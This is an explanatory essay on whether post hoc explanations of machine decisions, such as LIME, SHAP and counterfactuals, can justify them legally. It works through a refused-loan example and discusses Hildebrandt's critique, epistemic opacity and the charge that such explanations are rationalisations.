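# Explaining, justifying and rationalising machine decisions: Hildebrandt's critique and the debate over post hoc explanation in law

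## What it means to explain, justify or rationalise a machine's decision

Banks, hospitals, universities and public offices use computer systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the officials who make them. People usually want to know why a decision went against them, and often nobody can tell by inspecting the system. Explainable AI, a field of computer science, tries to answer them, in many cases by constructing an account of the output after the system has produced it. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about the value of such accounts. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that even a correct explanation of what caused an output does not show that the decision was lawful. Other critics call the accounts mere rationalisations, and some defenders reply that human officials do no better when they give reasons for their decisions. The dispute depends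 on the meanings of "explain", "justify" and "reason", which people use loosely but which can be distinguished using the example of a refused loan.

### A refused loan

Ana applies to her bank for a loan. The bank's model uses her income, job status, existing debts and credit history to estimate the probability that she will fail to repay. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds a set threshold, and it refuses Ana, whose estimate is 0.8. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026), from which this example is adapted, also points out that most so-called decision systems only make recommendations, which an official can ignore. The bank's refusal counts as an automated decision whether the model decides or only recommends, because the term covers any decision about a person that a computer system makes or that rests heavily on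 its output.

The bank could have used written rules. Someone at head office would decide to refuse every applicant with two defaults in the past year, a programmer would code the rule, and anyone with access to the code could find the line that led to Ana's refusal. Nobody writes the rules of a learned model. Its developers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and feed it the records of past borrowers. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and what those borrowers did. In a neural network there are too many weights for anyone to monitor this process directly, as *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* observes, and inspecting the finished model does not easily reveal which patterns it uses.

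Researchers disagree about how much of this a model's own developers can understand. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) treats the training procedure as transparent, since students in a first machine-learning class often write it, and only the trained network as opaque. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) finds the learning opaque too, because designers with full access to the process may still not understand how the network learns. The two positions are closer than they look, since a developer can know the rule for updating weights and still be unable to tell why training on these borrowers' records produced a function that gives Ana 0.8.

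Some of Ana's ignorance has a simpler cause. Lazar notes in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that companies often keep their systems secret. Publishing the model would remove only that part of her ignorance. Even a published system can have more parts than any one person can follow. Learned models also tend to lack the smooth mathematical behaviour that makes a formula easy to grasp, so a slightly higher income might lower the risk score in one range and raise it in another. Being able to read each part doesn't guarantee understanding the whole, either. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) gives the example of a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many small decision trees. One can in principle decipher every relation in it and still not understand its overall logic.

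### Opacity and transparency

Philosophers discuss this as epistemic opacity, a notion that Paul Humphreys introduced for computer simulations. He first described it in 2004, writing that most steps of a simulation are not "open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defined it exactly. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person is then ignorant of at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to a person if and only if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all of them. A process is epistemically transparent to a person who knows every element that matters to why it gave its result.

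On this definition, opacity is always relative to a person. The refusal is opaque to Ana partly because the bank has told her nothing, which could change. The developer can print out every weight, but the model is still opaque to her because a human reader's capacity is limited, and that will not change. Humphreys later extended the idea to neural networks, calling it "representational opacity". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains this as the possibility that the features a network constructs may have no clear meaning for experts in the relevant field. The bank's model might blend income, debt and length of employment into one quantity that no banker has a word for.

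The word "relevant" matters a great deal here, but Humphreys leaves its meaning open because what counts will depend on the kind of process. He notes that even in mathematics, one reader may regard a step as part of what justifies a theorem while another finds it too trivial to mention. *Grounds for trust* (2019) takes the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification, which the person must be able to access and survey. Those steps justify believing the 0.8, however, and Ana might accept the 0.8 and still object to the refusal. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) is more permissive. It counts an element as relevant if the person can cite it to explain the output, and the element may be a physical structure, a mathematical state or even a reason. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) considers the whole approach too narrow and treats opacity as a disposition to resist understanding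 as well as knowledge.

Someone who knew and understood every weight and every multiplication could retrace how Ana's file became 0.8. She would not learn from this whether anything in the file was a good reason to refuse Ana a loan.

### Causes and reasons

"Why did the bank refuse me?" can be a request for causes, answered by describing what led to what: the file went in, the score came out above the threshold, and the system sent a letter. It can also be a request for reasons, the considerations that someone thought favoured refusing the applicant, or that really did. A causal answer can be true but nearly useless. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) imagine a bank telling a refused applicant that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'", and compare this with saying "because I said so" to a child who asks about a second piece of candy. They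 hold that an answer explains only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, equips the hearer to act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. This last condition is weaker than faithfulness, which many critics of machine explanations want. A *faithful* explanation correctly reports what produced the output.

Reasons can be normative or motivating. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moved anyone, while a motivating reason is the consideration that moved someone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be an honest Chancellor's motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor introduces the same tax because it will help her husband's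 low-sugar drinks company. Reducing child obesity is still a normative reason for the tax, but it isn't her motivating reason.

A person can also be moved by a consideration that does not favour the action. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity, but she has been faithful, so the consideration that moves him does not favour killing her. The encyclopedia also distinguishes what *explains* the killing, which is the fact that Othello believes she was unfaithful, from what *motivates* him, which is the supposed infidelity itself. An example from Parfit combines both kinds of mismatch. A man jumps into a canal because of something he believes, although he has no normative reason to jump. He also has a strong reason not to jump, but it does not move him because he has not noticed that the canal is frozen.

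It is disputed whether a credit model has motivating reasons. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* denies that explanation methods reveal any, because it is unclear how the internal states of a black-box model could amount to the normative attitudes that motivating reasons involve. On most accounts, to be moved by a consideration, one has to see something in its favour. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, defend the view that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by the system's own practical reasons, arguing from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. Ana's case does not require settling this dispute, because whether her defaults or her postcode pushed the score over the threshold is a matter of fact either way, and this fact can play the role that a motive plays for a human official.

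### Good reasons, bad reasons and the reasons that did the work

The bank's letter to Ana gives a reason for refusing her. That reason may or may not have produced the refusal, and it may or may not count in favour of refusing her. All four combinations can occur if we suppose that Ana has two recent defaults, which count in favour of refusal, and a postcode that is a proxy for ethnicity and not a proper ground for refusing anyone.

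| | The stated reason is a good one | The stated reason is not a good one |
|---|---|---|
| **It produced the refusal** | The defaults pushed Ana's score over the threshold, and the bank cites the defaults. | The postcode pushed her score over, and the bank admits it. |
| **It did not produce the refusal** | The postcode pushed her score over. The bank then finds the defaults in her file and cites them. | The postcode pushed her score over. The bank cites an unpaid bill that belongs to another customer. |

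To rationalise a decision, in the ordinary sense, is to present reasons as its basis when they did not produce it. Both cases in the lower row qualify, whether or not the reason is a good one. Besold and Uckelman remark that many people are good at rationalising their own intuitive decisions, and that we generally do not accept the results as adequate explanations.

Justification divides the table by column rather than by row. The defaults were in Ana's file all along, and they count in favour of refusing her whether or not the bank's system responded to them. A loan officer who finds them a week later has found a real reason, so a reason found afterwards can still justify a decision. But the officer may not write that the bank refused Ana *because of* the defaults. If she writes instead that the model relied on the postcode, that she has since gone through the file, and that the defaults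 would be enough by themselves, she justifies the refusal without rationalising it. A bank that only admits the model relied on the postcode has explained the refusal faithfully but has not justified it.

One good reason rarely settles whether a decision is justified. Ana may have a steady job, which counts against refusing her, and someone has to weigh that against the reason for refusal. A justification is also not the same as a story Ana will accept. Tajouri and colleagues describe justifications as reasons that aim to make a decision acceptable, and hold that decisions must be justified in the eyes of their recipients. But Ana might be as satisfied with a polite, unchecked reason based on another customer's unpaid bill as with the truth.

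A legal justification shows that a decision follows from valid legal norms applied to the facts. According to Yeung and Weller (2018), in *How is 'transparency' understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?*, this requires that the decision-maker had the authority to decide, took no forbidden factor into account, followed the required procedure (at least if she is a public official), and reached a result within the range the law allows. The condition about forbidden factors concerns what actually went into the decision. If ethnicity did, the defaults that the officer found later may show that the bank was entitled to refuse Ana, but they cannot show that it refused her lawfully. Yeung and Weller conclude that an explanation is necessary for legal justification but never sufficient. That seems right wherever lawfulness depends on how a decision was made. If it depends only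 on the result, a good reason from any source might be enough.

Donald Davidson, in a 1963 paper, used "rationalization" differently, to mean any explanation of an act by the agent's own reasons, with no suggestion of bad faith. Such an explanation shows the act in a favourable light, at least from the agent's point of view, but Davidson insisted that it is also a causal explanation. He argued, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* summarises it, that a person may have many reasons for doing something yet do it for only one of them, and that only causation can distinguish that one. Someone who vacuums early in the morning may know both that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, yet act on only one of these reasons. Davidson's rationalizations therefore belong in the upper row of the table, where the reason caused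 the act, and rationalisations in the everyday sense belong in the lower.

### Accounts that come after the output

Someone has to know what the model did before they can tell which row Ana's letter belongs in. The bank can check this directly if the model is interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to follow its actual computation from input to output. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a short formula that adds points for recent defaults and subtracts points for income and a good credit history. A post hoc explanation is an account that a separate method or text supplies after the model has produced its output. One such method fits a surrogate model, a simple imitation of the complex one.

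Tajouri and colleagues also show what such an account looks like for an applicant in Ana's position. They use SHAP, a method that divides a score among the features that went into it. It starts from 0.4, the model's average output, adds 0.3 for two recent defaults and 0.2 for a low income, and subtracts 0.1 for a stable job, giving 0.8. If the bank's threshold is 0.7, neither the defaults nor the low income alone would raise the score above it. Whether a feature produced the refusal is often a matter of degree, and a letter that cites only the defaults gives Ana only part of the reason.

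The figures may not answer Ana's question. SHAP makes its contributions add up to the score by design, so the correct total is no evidence that they describe how the network got there. Even if they do, Ana may still ask whether a low income, which added 0.2 to her risk score, is a good enough reason to refuse a woman with a steady job. Any explanation the bank sends her raises the same two questions: whether it describes what happened, and whether a true description would justify the decision.

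## Hildebrandt's argument that explaining an output does not justify a decision

Suppose the bank could explain perfectly to Ana how its model turned her file into a score of 0.8. In *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning* (2022), Mireille Hildebrandt argues that this explanation would do nothing by itself to justify refusing her. Hildebrandt is a research professor of law at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and has also held a chair at a computer science institute. The paper distinguishes explanations from legal justifications and proposes that people in Ana's position should learn about the choices that shaped the system before it computed anything.

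### Causes and legal reasons

Hildebrandt begins with the purpose of explanations in European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people who face certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars have argued at length about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, and Hildebrandt thinks they have spilt too much ink on it. She cares about what the information is for, which is contesting the decision. She agrees with the legal scholar Margot Kaminski that people must receive enough to do that without taking a course in computer science. Her argument then goes roughly like this:

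1. People have a right to information about automated decisions so that they can contest them.
2. Computer scientists respond with accounts of how a system reached its output, and these accounts describe causes.
3. Only reasons that valid legal norms supply can legally justify a decision.
4. The fact that something caused an output is not, by itself, a reason of that kind.
5. So even a complete and correct account of the causes does not justify the decision.

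Hildebrandt cites methods for removing bias from data and algorithms, and counterfactual explanations, as evidence of how computer scientists read the right. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the outcome to change. Ana, for example, might learn that she would have received the loan with an income 5,000 euros higher. Hildebrandt says that such efforts are "entirely focused" on how systems came to their decisions. This fits the methods she names but is too sweeping, since Besold and Uckelman had already asked that explanations serve the purpose of the person's question. She also warns that lawyers and computer scientists use "justification" for different things, so each group can believe that the other has already dealt with the problem.

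Lawyers sometimes ask about causes, as when a court deciding whether a company must pay for an injury wants to know whether the company's conduct led to it. But to show that a decision was lawful, Hildebrandt accepts only "reasons provided by the applicable legal norms". This excludes all mere causes and also many sensible considerations. If a statute lets an office refuse building permits only on grounds of safety, the office cannot refuse one because the house would be ugly.

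For public bodies, this follows from the principle of legality, under which they may use only the powers that the constitution and legislation give them. Hildebrandt argues that it also applies to banks, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises the freedom to conduct a business only in accordance with the law. This is less obvious, since many people assume that a bank may do whatever no rule forbids. A bank has discretion over whom it lends to, but it must inform applicants, act reasonably and not discriminate.

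### The judge who had a bad breakfast

Hildebrandt imagines that a judge convicts her of murder and explains the decision with a long story. The judge's wife has left, breakfast was bad, and the judge is tired of listening to defendants like her. Hildebrandt says this should not worry her. The story may be entirely true, but it is not a legal ground for conviction. A court of appeal will overturn the verdict unless the judge can also find legally valid reasons.

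The judge in the story has hidden nothing, yet the conviction is as groundless as it would have been if the judge had kept quiet. Knowing more about the judge's brain would not justify the conviction, and on Hildebrandt's view, knowing more about the inside of a neural network would not justify its decisions either.

But the example also counts against people who defend automated decisions by saying that nobody knows the real reasons behind human decisions either. Hildebrandt can grant that for the sake of argument, because the defendant was protected whether or not anyone knew the judge's real reasons. The judge had to give grounds from a limited set, and a second court could reject them. A defender of the bank's model therefore has to show where its legal reasoning is. A score of 0.8 contains none, so somebody at the bank has to supply it.

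A judge in a foul mood could convict first and write a respectable judgment afterwards. An earlier version of the example, in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), offers a partial answer to this worry. Hildebrandt writes there that judges must refer to a set of available legal reasons, which restricts their ability to decide one way or the other. If the evidence points firmly to acquittal, a judge couldn't write a respectable judgment for conviction. The answer is weaker in a close case, where a competent judge could write a sound judgment for either side. The judge's breakfast might then determine the verdict, and an appeal court reading the papers would see nothing wrong. Hildebrandt's example doesn't test this possibility, because the judge in it admits what influenced the decision.

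In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, Hildebrandt gives part of her answer to why legal reasons protect people when causal accounts do not. She traces the contestability of law to natural language. Legal norms consist of words whose meanings are not fully settled, so a person affected by a norm can offer a different reading of it, and a court then has to choose a reading and justify the choice. Ana can argue that a payment she withheld during a dispute is not a "default" within the meaning of her contract. She can check whether a weight in the bank's network has the value that the bank reports, but she cannot offer a different reading of it.

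### What explanations are still good for

Hildebrandt still sees a use for explanations. In private law, the person who brings a claim normally has to prove it, so Ana would have to prove discrimination when the evidence is inside the bank's system. According to Hildebrandt, the GDPR reverses this burden when personal data are involved, by requiring the bank to have a legal ground for processing Ana's data and to be able to demonstrate that it respects the principles of data protection. She argues that the bank must also explain fully automated decisions, and the explanation may contain evidence of unlawful bias. If it shows that Ana's postcode raised her score, Ana can use it as evidence against the bank. Similarly, a party who learns that a judge is biased can ask for a different judge.

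In the slides for a June 2022 talk, *The New 'Methodenstreit' in ML*, Hildebrandt wrote that the explanation the GDPR requires does not justify the decision, because justification depends on other areas of law, but that it helps people contest the decision "on grounds of fact".

Explanations can therefore defeat a justification without being able to supply one. This seems the most defensible version of Hildebrandt's position, though some of her wording is stronger. In 2019 she wrote that an automated decision should be "justifiable independently of how the system came to its conclusion". That can't be right in general if Yeung and Weller's condition about forbidden factors holds. A bank that has to show it did not rely on ethnicity cannot do so by citing its freedom to choose its customers.

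An explanation helps Ana only if it is faithful. If the bank's explanation method overlooks the postcode, Ana loses her evidence and may never learn it existed. Hildebrandt says little about this risk. In the 2019 article, she writes that software now provides insight into the specific parameters that determined an individual decision, and she cites LIME, a method that fits a surrogate model near a single case. Much of the value she still sees in explanations depends on whether such methods identify what determined a decision, which is an empirical question.

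Legal justification can also require very little. In another of Hildebrandt's examples from 2019, a seller refuses credit for an online purchase because of a system that relies on trivial data such as the customer's birth date and the time of day. If there is no reason to suspect prohibited discrimination, she writes, the freedom to contract may be enough to justify the refusal. Consumer law or financial services law may demand more, and the 2022 paper puts more stress on such limits. If they don't, the refusal is lawful but the customer gets hardly any reason for it, and might well prefer an explanation.

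### Counting cups

In her positive proposal, Hildebrandt connects the word "meaningful" in the GDPR with a German distinction between *Erklären*, explaining something by laws or causes, and *Verstehen*, understanding what it means. The distinction is associated with the *Methodenstreit*, a nineteenth-century dispute over method. Some scholars wanted the social sciences to look for universal laws like those of physics. Others, including Wilhelm Dilthey and Max Weber, opposed a single scientific method modelled on the natural sciences. Hildebrandt sees the same dispute returning in machine learning, where people offer the mathematical logic of a system as if it made a decision understandable.

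Hildebrandt uses the example of counting the cups in a building to show what the mathematics leaves out. Someone must first decide what qualifies as a cup, including whether to count small glasses that people drink espresso from or cups they use only for soup. The answer depends on why one wants the number. A researcher might write a definition and send assistants to count, but they may misapply it and still come back with a number, and every later calculation will then contain the mistake. Hildebrandt takes from the sociologists Michel Callon and John Law the general point that quantification first requires qualification, meaning deciding what counts as what.

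A lender has to count things that are hard to define, such as "inability to pay back a loan". No database records inability itself, so developers choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Hildebrandt says their choice is usually pragmatic. The data must exist and satisfy certain statistical assumptions, and should preferably be cheap and easy to calculate with. Her 2022 slides give examples from other fields, such as income as a proxy for well-being and labelled X-rays as a proxy for correct diagnoses.

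In the X-ray example, the proxy can conceal disagreement. Radiologists disagree about what an image shows, and the same radiologist may label similar images differently. Developers can smooth out these disagreements, but Hildebrandt notes that the disagreement may be what matters. In other projects, paid workers apply a researcher's labels, and they may be tired or understand the labels differently. Training runs the same way however good or bad the labels are, and it can produce a highly accurate model, where "accurate" means that the model agrees with the labels.

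Hildebrandt's 2019 article describes a model whose use could have killed people. Researchers trained it on patient records to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to send to hospital. It performed well on the data, but it treated asthma, chest pain and recent heart problems as signs of low risk, when doctors immediately recognised them as signs of high risk. Doctors routinely send patients with these conditions to hospital, which may be why those patients did better than others. The recorded outcomes were therefore a poor measure of the danger of leaving someone with asthma at home.

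A faithful explanation of that model would have shown that asthma lowered the score. But a reader would need to know how hospitals treat asthma patients to see that this was a terrible reason for keeping anyone out of hospital. That supports Hildebrandt's claim that causal explanation is not enough. Yet the doctors could catch the error only because they could see which indicators the model used, and Hildebrandt remarks that a deep network would have hidden them. So the case is equally good evidence that understanding needs explanation. She would probably not object, since she says she wants to show how the two depend on each other.

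She also worries that people come to treat the proxy as the real thing. Fairness is a vague idea, so a developer may replace it with a particular distribution of outcomes in a dataset, and then begin to regard the ordinary notion as an imprecise approximation of that distribution. The measure leaves out being heard, which Hildebrandt's slides suggest can be part of fairness.

### Explication and Ana's loan

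Hildebrandt calls sharing this kind of understanding "explication". The term comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who built on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a wink. Describing a wink as a rapid contraction of the muscles around an eye is correct but does not convey what the wink meant. Similarly, explicating a machine-learning system means sharing the meaning of its design choices: what its developers decided to count as what, and on what assumptions.

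In Ana's case, the SHAP figures attributed 0.3 of her score to two recent defaults. An explication would examine what "default" means. Suppose the developers counted every bill more than thirty days overdue, and Ana had withheld two payments from a phone company in a dispute she later won. The figure of 0.3 might be faithful to the model, but Ana would still have a good objection, because her unpaid bills didn't indicate the inability to pay that "default" was supposed to represent.

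Other choices in the system are open to similar questions. The job status field may have one code for permanent contracts and another for everything else, so that a freelancer with ten years of steady work looks the same as someone who started last week. The bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so they are an uncertain guide to how the people it turned away would have repaid. Somebody at the bank, not the model, set the threshold of 0.7 by deciding how much risk to accept. Ana could understand and dispute each of these points without knowing any mathematics.

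Hildebrandt writes that, in addition to disclosure, people affected by the choice of proxies should have the opportunity to "co-construct" the meaning that a system gives to their actions. The 2022 paper describes no procedure for this. It is hard to see how a large bank would do it, or who would decide when applicants and the bank disagreed about what counts as a default.

She also suggests using a system's failures. The anthropologist Anders Munk and two colleagues trained a neural network on 175,000 Facebook comments to predict which emoji people would use in response. It did no better than human players and failed on ambiguous comments, so the researchers used it to find comments that needed interpretation. Hildebrandt concludes that fraud investigators might treat an outlier as a case to examine carefully, not as a suspect. The bank could invite Ana to a conversation if her file resembled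 no earlier one. But the method is harder to apply to lending. Munk's group knew when the network was wrong because they had the real reactions, whereas the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it cannot recognise most of its wrongful refusals as failures.

### From a transparency right to agonistic machine learning

Hildebrandt had been working towards this position for a decade. *The Dawn of a Critical Transparency Right for the Profiling Era* (2012) dates from when the GDPR was still a draft. In it, she discusses "smart" environments that monitor people and adapt to them in real time, and finds traditional data protection ineffective against profiling. She considered the draft's most revolutionary change to be the right to be informed about the potential consequences of being profiled, ranking it above the much more famous right to be forgotten. Even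 then, she was interested in what a profile would do to someone as well as in how a computer produced it.

By 2019 Hildebrandt wanted people to be able to contest the design as well. She proposed "agonistic machine learning", under which companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning would have to explore alternative ways of turning the same person or event into data and modelling it. She starts from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's textbook definition, in which a program learns if its performance at a task T, by a measure P, improves with experience E. Someone has to choose the task, the measure and the experience. The bank's task is to predict whether Ana will default, but a different team could have built a system to find the largest loan she could comfortably repay, and it would have sorted the same applicants differently.

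Following Mitchell, Hildebrandt argues that a learner without prior assumptions could not classify any new case, so no design is neutral. People can only ask whether a particular bias makes sense or is unfair. "Agonistic" is a term from democratic theory for a lasting, productive contest between views. She preferred it to "adversarial" because security researchers already used "adversarial" for something else. As a practical step, she points to a proposal by Jake Hofman, Amit Sharma and Duncan Watts that researchers who claim to confirm a hypothesis should publicly register their design and measures in advance.

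The 2022 paper opens with a precedent for this faith in contestation, taken from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies. When American courts began to admit DNA evidence, the databases contained mainly samples from white Americans, which led to mistaken matches for African Americans. Challenges in criminal trials exposed the problem and brought population genetics into the field. The precedent is encouraging, but most people refused by a bank don't have the lawyer and the day in court that a murder defendant has. In 2019 Hildebrandt pointed to a partial remedy in the GDPR, which allows individuals to mandate an organisation to act for them.

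Hildebrandt does not use the terms "rationalisation" or "epistemic transparency" in her 2019 and 2022 articles, though both are common in this debate. She usually uses "transparency" to mean a legal right to information about profiling, not Humphreys' condition of knowing every relevant element of a process. One could combine the two by counting the choice of proxies among the relevant elements, but Hildebrandt does not propose this extension of Humphreys.

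The charge of rationalisation is that the stated reasons did not produce the decision, but Hildebrandt's complaint would apply even if the bank had been completely honest about what caused its decision. She seems fairly unconcerned with what moved the decision-maker. In her slides she writes of ["motivation rather than motive"], and by "motivation" she means the legal grounds that a decision-maker states, which is nearly the opposite of what philosophers call a motivating reason.

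### Would knowing the design tell Ana why she was refused?

In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, the legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi object to the view, held by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll among others, that public bodies can satisfy the duty to give reasons by explaining how they designed an algorithm. They give the example of an official who denies someone a benefit and refuses to say why. Instead, she explains who appointed her and under which laws, and shows that she takes care to avoid bias. All of this may be true and informative, but it justifies only the arrangements around the decision, and the person who was denied the benefit still doesn't know why.

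Sarid and Ben-Zvi give two reasons why this matters. First, treating someone as a rational person means explaining why the state used its power against her in particular. Second, an official who has to assess how dangerous a prisoner is must be able to show how she did so in that prisoner's case. Facts about the tool's design justify at most her decision to use it. They accept that the second problem shrinks if a statute expressly authorises officials to rely on an algorithm, and that speed and accuracy may sometimes make the loss worth bearing. The objection applies less directly to Ana's bank, which is not the state, but Ana has much the same complaint as the woman who was denied the benefit.

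Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that an official's indirect reasons for trusting an algorithm, such as its record of accuracy, are not enough. They accept indirect reasons when direct ones run out, for example when an agency faces real uncertainty and simply has to choose. When an algorithm makes a prediction, however, something in the prisoner's file made one outcome more probable than the other, and the official acts on it without being able to tell the prisoner what it was.

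Hildebrandt could give a better reply, starting from how Sarid and Ben-Zvi define their target. They treat information about design, such as which dataset or technique the developers used, as "content-neutral", and contrast it with information about the normative criteria that officials will apply. Most of what Hildebrandt wants to explicate belongs with the criteria. Telling Ana that the bank counts any bill more than thirty days overdue as a default is very different from telling her who appointed the loan officer. Such information can even help with the official's duty to the prisoner. Suppose the statute requires the official to decide whether the prisoner is dangerous, but the model predicts whether the police will arrest him again. Only someone who knows about that proxy can ask whether the official has made the decision the statute requires.

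Hildebrandt does not offer explication as a substitute for legal reasons either. The bank would still have to show that it was entitled to refuse Ana, whatever it told her about its proxies. In 2019 Hildebrandt also endorsed counterfactual explanations, which do concern the individual case, and added that the model, not the applicant, might be what "would need to change".

Even so, part of the objection still holds, because everyone the bank's model scores would receive the same explication of its proxies. Suppose the model refused Ben because of his existing debts and Ana because of her disputed phone bills. Both would learn what the bank counts as a default, but Ana would not learn that this definition led to her refusal. For that, she needs a faithful explanation of her own score.

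## The charge that post hoc explanations are rationalisations

Ana's bank would probably use software such as LIME or SHAP to explain her own score. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call the explanations such software produces "insincere-by-design". In their view, the software finds reasons that fit the refusal, and the bank presents them as the reasons for it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants courts, hospitals and lenders to use models that need no separate explanation. Whether these critics are right depends partly on what the software computes.

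### What the software computes

LIME explains a decision using only the inputs and outputs of the bank's model (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). The program makes thousands of altered copies of Ana's file, runs each through the model and records the outputs. It then fits a simple formula g to those outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features, giving the most weight to the copies that most resemble the original. Specifically, g minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies z, where f is the bank's model and π(z) is the weight given to each copy. A cap on the number of features keeps g short. The bank reports the feature weights in g as the explanation. To make altered copies of a text, the program deletes words, and for photographs it greys out patches.

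SHAP, which supplied the earlier figures for Ana's defaults and income, uses a rule from game theory for dividing costs. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the rule with a shared taxi. If Alice books, her good customer rating gets her a fare of 10 dollars, and adding Bob raises it by 10. If Bob books, his fare is 15 dollars, and adding Alice raises it by 5. Each person's share is the average of what they add in the two orders, so Alice owes 7.50 dollars and Bob 12.50. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals Ana's features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected score, and averages these changes over every possible order.

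Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only this division meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more. But most models cannot score a file with missing values. The software therefore fills the gaps with values from other people, often assuming that the features are independent, so it may score applicants who could hardly exist, such as a pensioner with a student's employment history.

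A counterfactual explanation needs no simplified model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for the altered file x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term penalises the gap between the model's score for the altered file, f(x′), and the desired score y′. The second penalises distance from the real file x. The program raises λ until the altered file's score is close enough to y′. To measure distance, they divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, and add up the results. This tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to read.

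Counterfactuals depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, college grades and entrance exam scores. With a cruder distance, one counterfactual gave a student a college average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. When they restricted race to its two recorded values, the program always changed Black students' race to white. This is useless as advice, but it is good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

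### One rule, two explanations

A model simple enough to check by hand illustrates the critics' worry. Suppose the bank computes a score f = income − debt²/10, with both amounts in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who reaches 30, so a high score is now good. Because the formula squares the debt, doubling the debt quadruples the deduction. The bank refuses both Ana and Ben.

| | Ana | Ben |
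|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 28 |
| Debt | 12 | 2 |
| Score | 25.6 | 27.6 |
| Local weight on debt | −2.4 | −0.4 |
| Local linear account | income − 2.4 × debt + 14.4 | income − 0.4 × debt + 0.4 |
| The other applicant's score on this account | 37.6 | 35.6 |

The local weight is the formula's slope at each person's debt, or −debt/5. LIME approximates these slopes by fitting a regression to nearby samples. The same rule applied to both applicants, yet debt appears to count six times as heavily against Ana as against Ben.

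Ana is 4.4 points short. The bank divides this by 2.4 points per thousand euros and tells her that cutting her debt by about 1,830 euros will be enough. She does so, but the bank refuses her again because her new score is 29.66. Each thousand she repays raises her score a little less than the one before, which a straight line can't show. A counterfactual search on the real formula would have found that she needed to repay 2,000 euros. Ben's local account is even less useful, because it implies that he should cut his debt by 6,000 euros when he owes only 2,000. He needs a higher income, since even with no debt he would score only 28.

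Wachter and colleagues had already found a more extreme form of the same fault. On a wavy curve, they used the slope at one point to estimate which input would bring the score down to −10, but the real score at that input was 91.5. They also showed that widening the region around the point could reverse the explanation, so that raising the input seemed to lower the score rather than raise it. They compare this to telling a driver which way is north. That is enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road that starts out northwards may double back.

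SHAP would describe Ana's refusal differently. If she and Ben were the bank's only applicants, the average score would be 26.6. SHAP would add 6 points for Ana's income and subtract 7 for her debt, which gives her score of 25.6. Her debt lowers her score by 14.4 points, but SHAP gives 7 because it compares her with an average applicant, whose debt lowers the score by 7.4. Both figures are correct, but she can't tell from either how much to repay.

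### The clerk and the pilots

The last row of the table illustrates Babic and Cohen's main complaint. Under Ana's explanation, Ben would have got a loan, and under Ben's, Ana would have. In their own example, a fictitious law school selects students with a small neural network. A straight line that accounts for one applicant's rejection would admit a second applicant whom the network also rejected, and the line that accounts for the second applicant's rejection would admit the first. Babic and Cohen compare the school to someone who turns a man down because they never date anyone under six feet, but a month later is dating a man who is five foot eight.

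The comparison is a little unfair. Under the same tax code, a tax office can truthfully tell one person that she will pay 40 cents in tax on her next euro and another that he will pay 20. Likewise, −2.4 and −0.4 both correctly give the effect of a small change in debt. The bank says something false only if it writes that it deducts 2.4 points for every thousand euros an applicant owes, or promises Ana that 1,830 euros will be enough. Her debt did produce the refusal, since she would have scored 40 without it, so the bank has named the right cause but misdescribed the rule.

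Babic and Cohen compare explanation software to a court clerk. A prisoner asks the clerk why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a school diploma in prison, and tells him that he was denied parole because he had none. The clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. Everyone who got parole might also have been wearing a blue T-shirt, and that pattern would have fitted just as well. Babic and Cohen argue that explanation software, like the clerk, cannot distinguish a pattern that fits the outputs from one that caused them.

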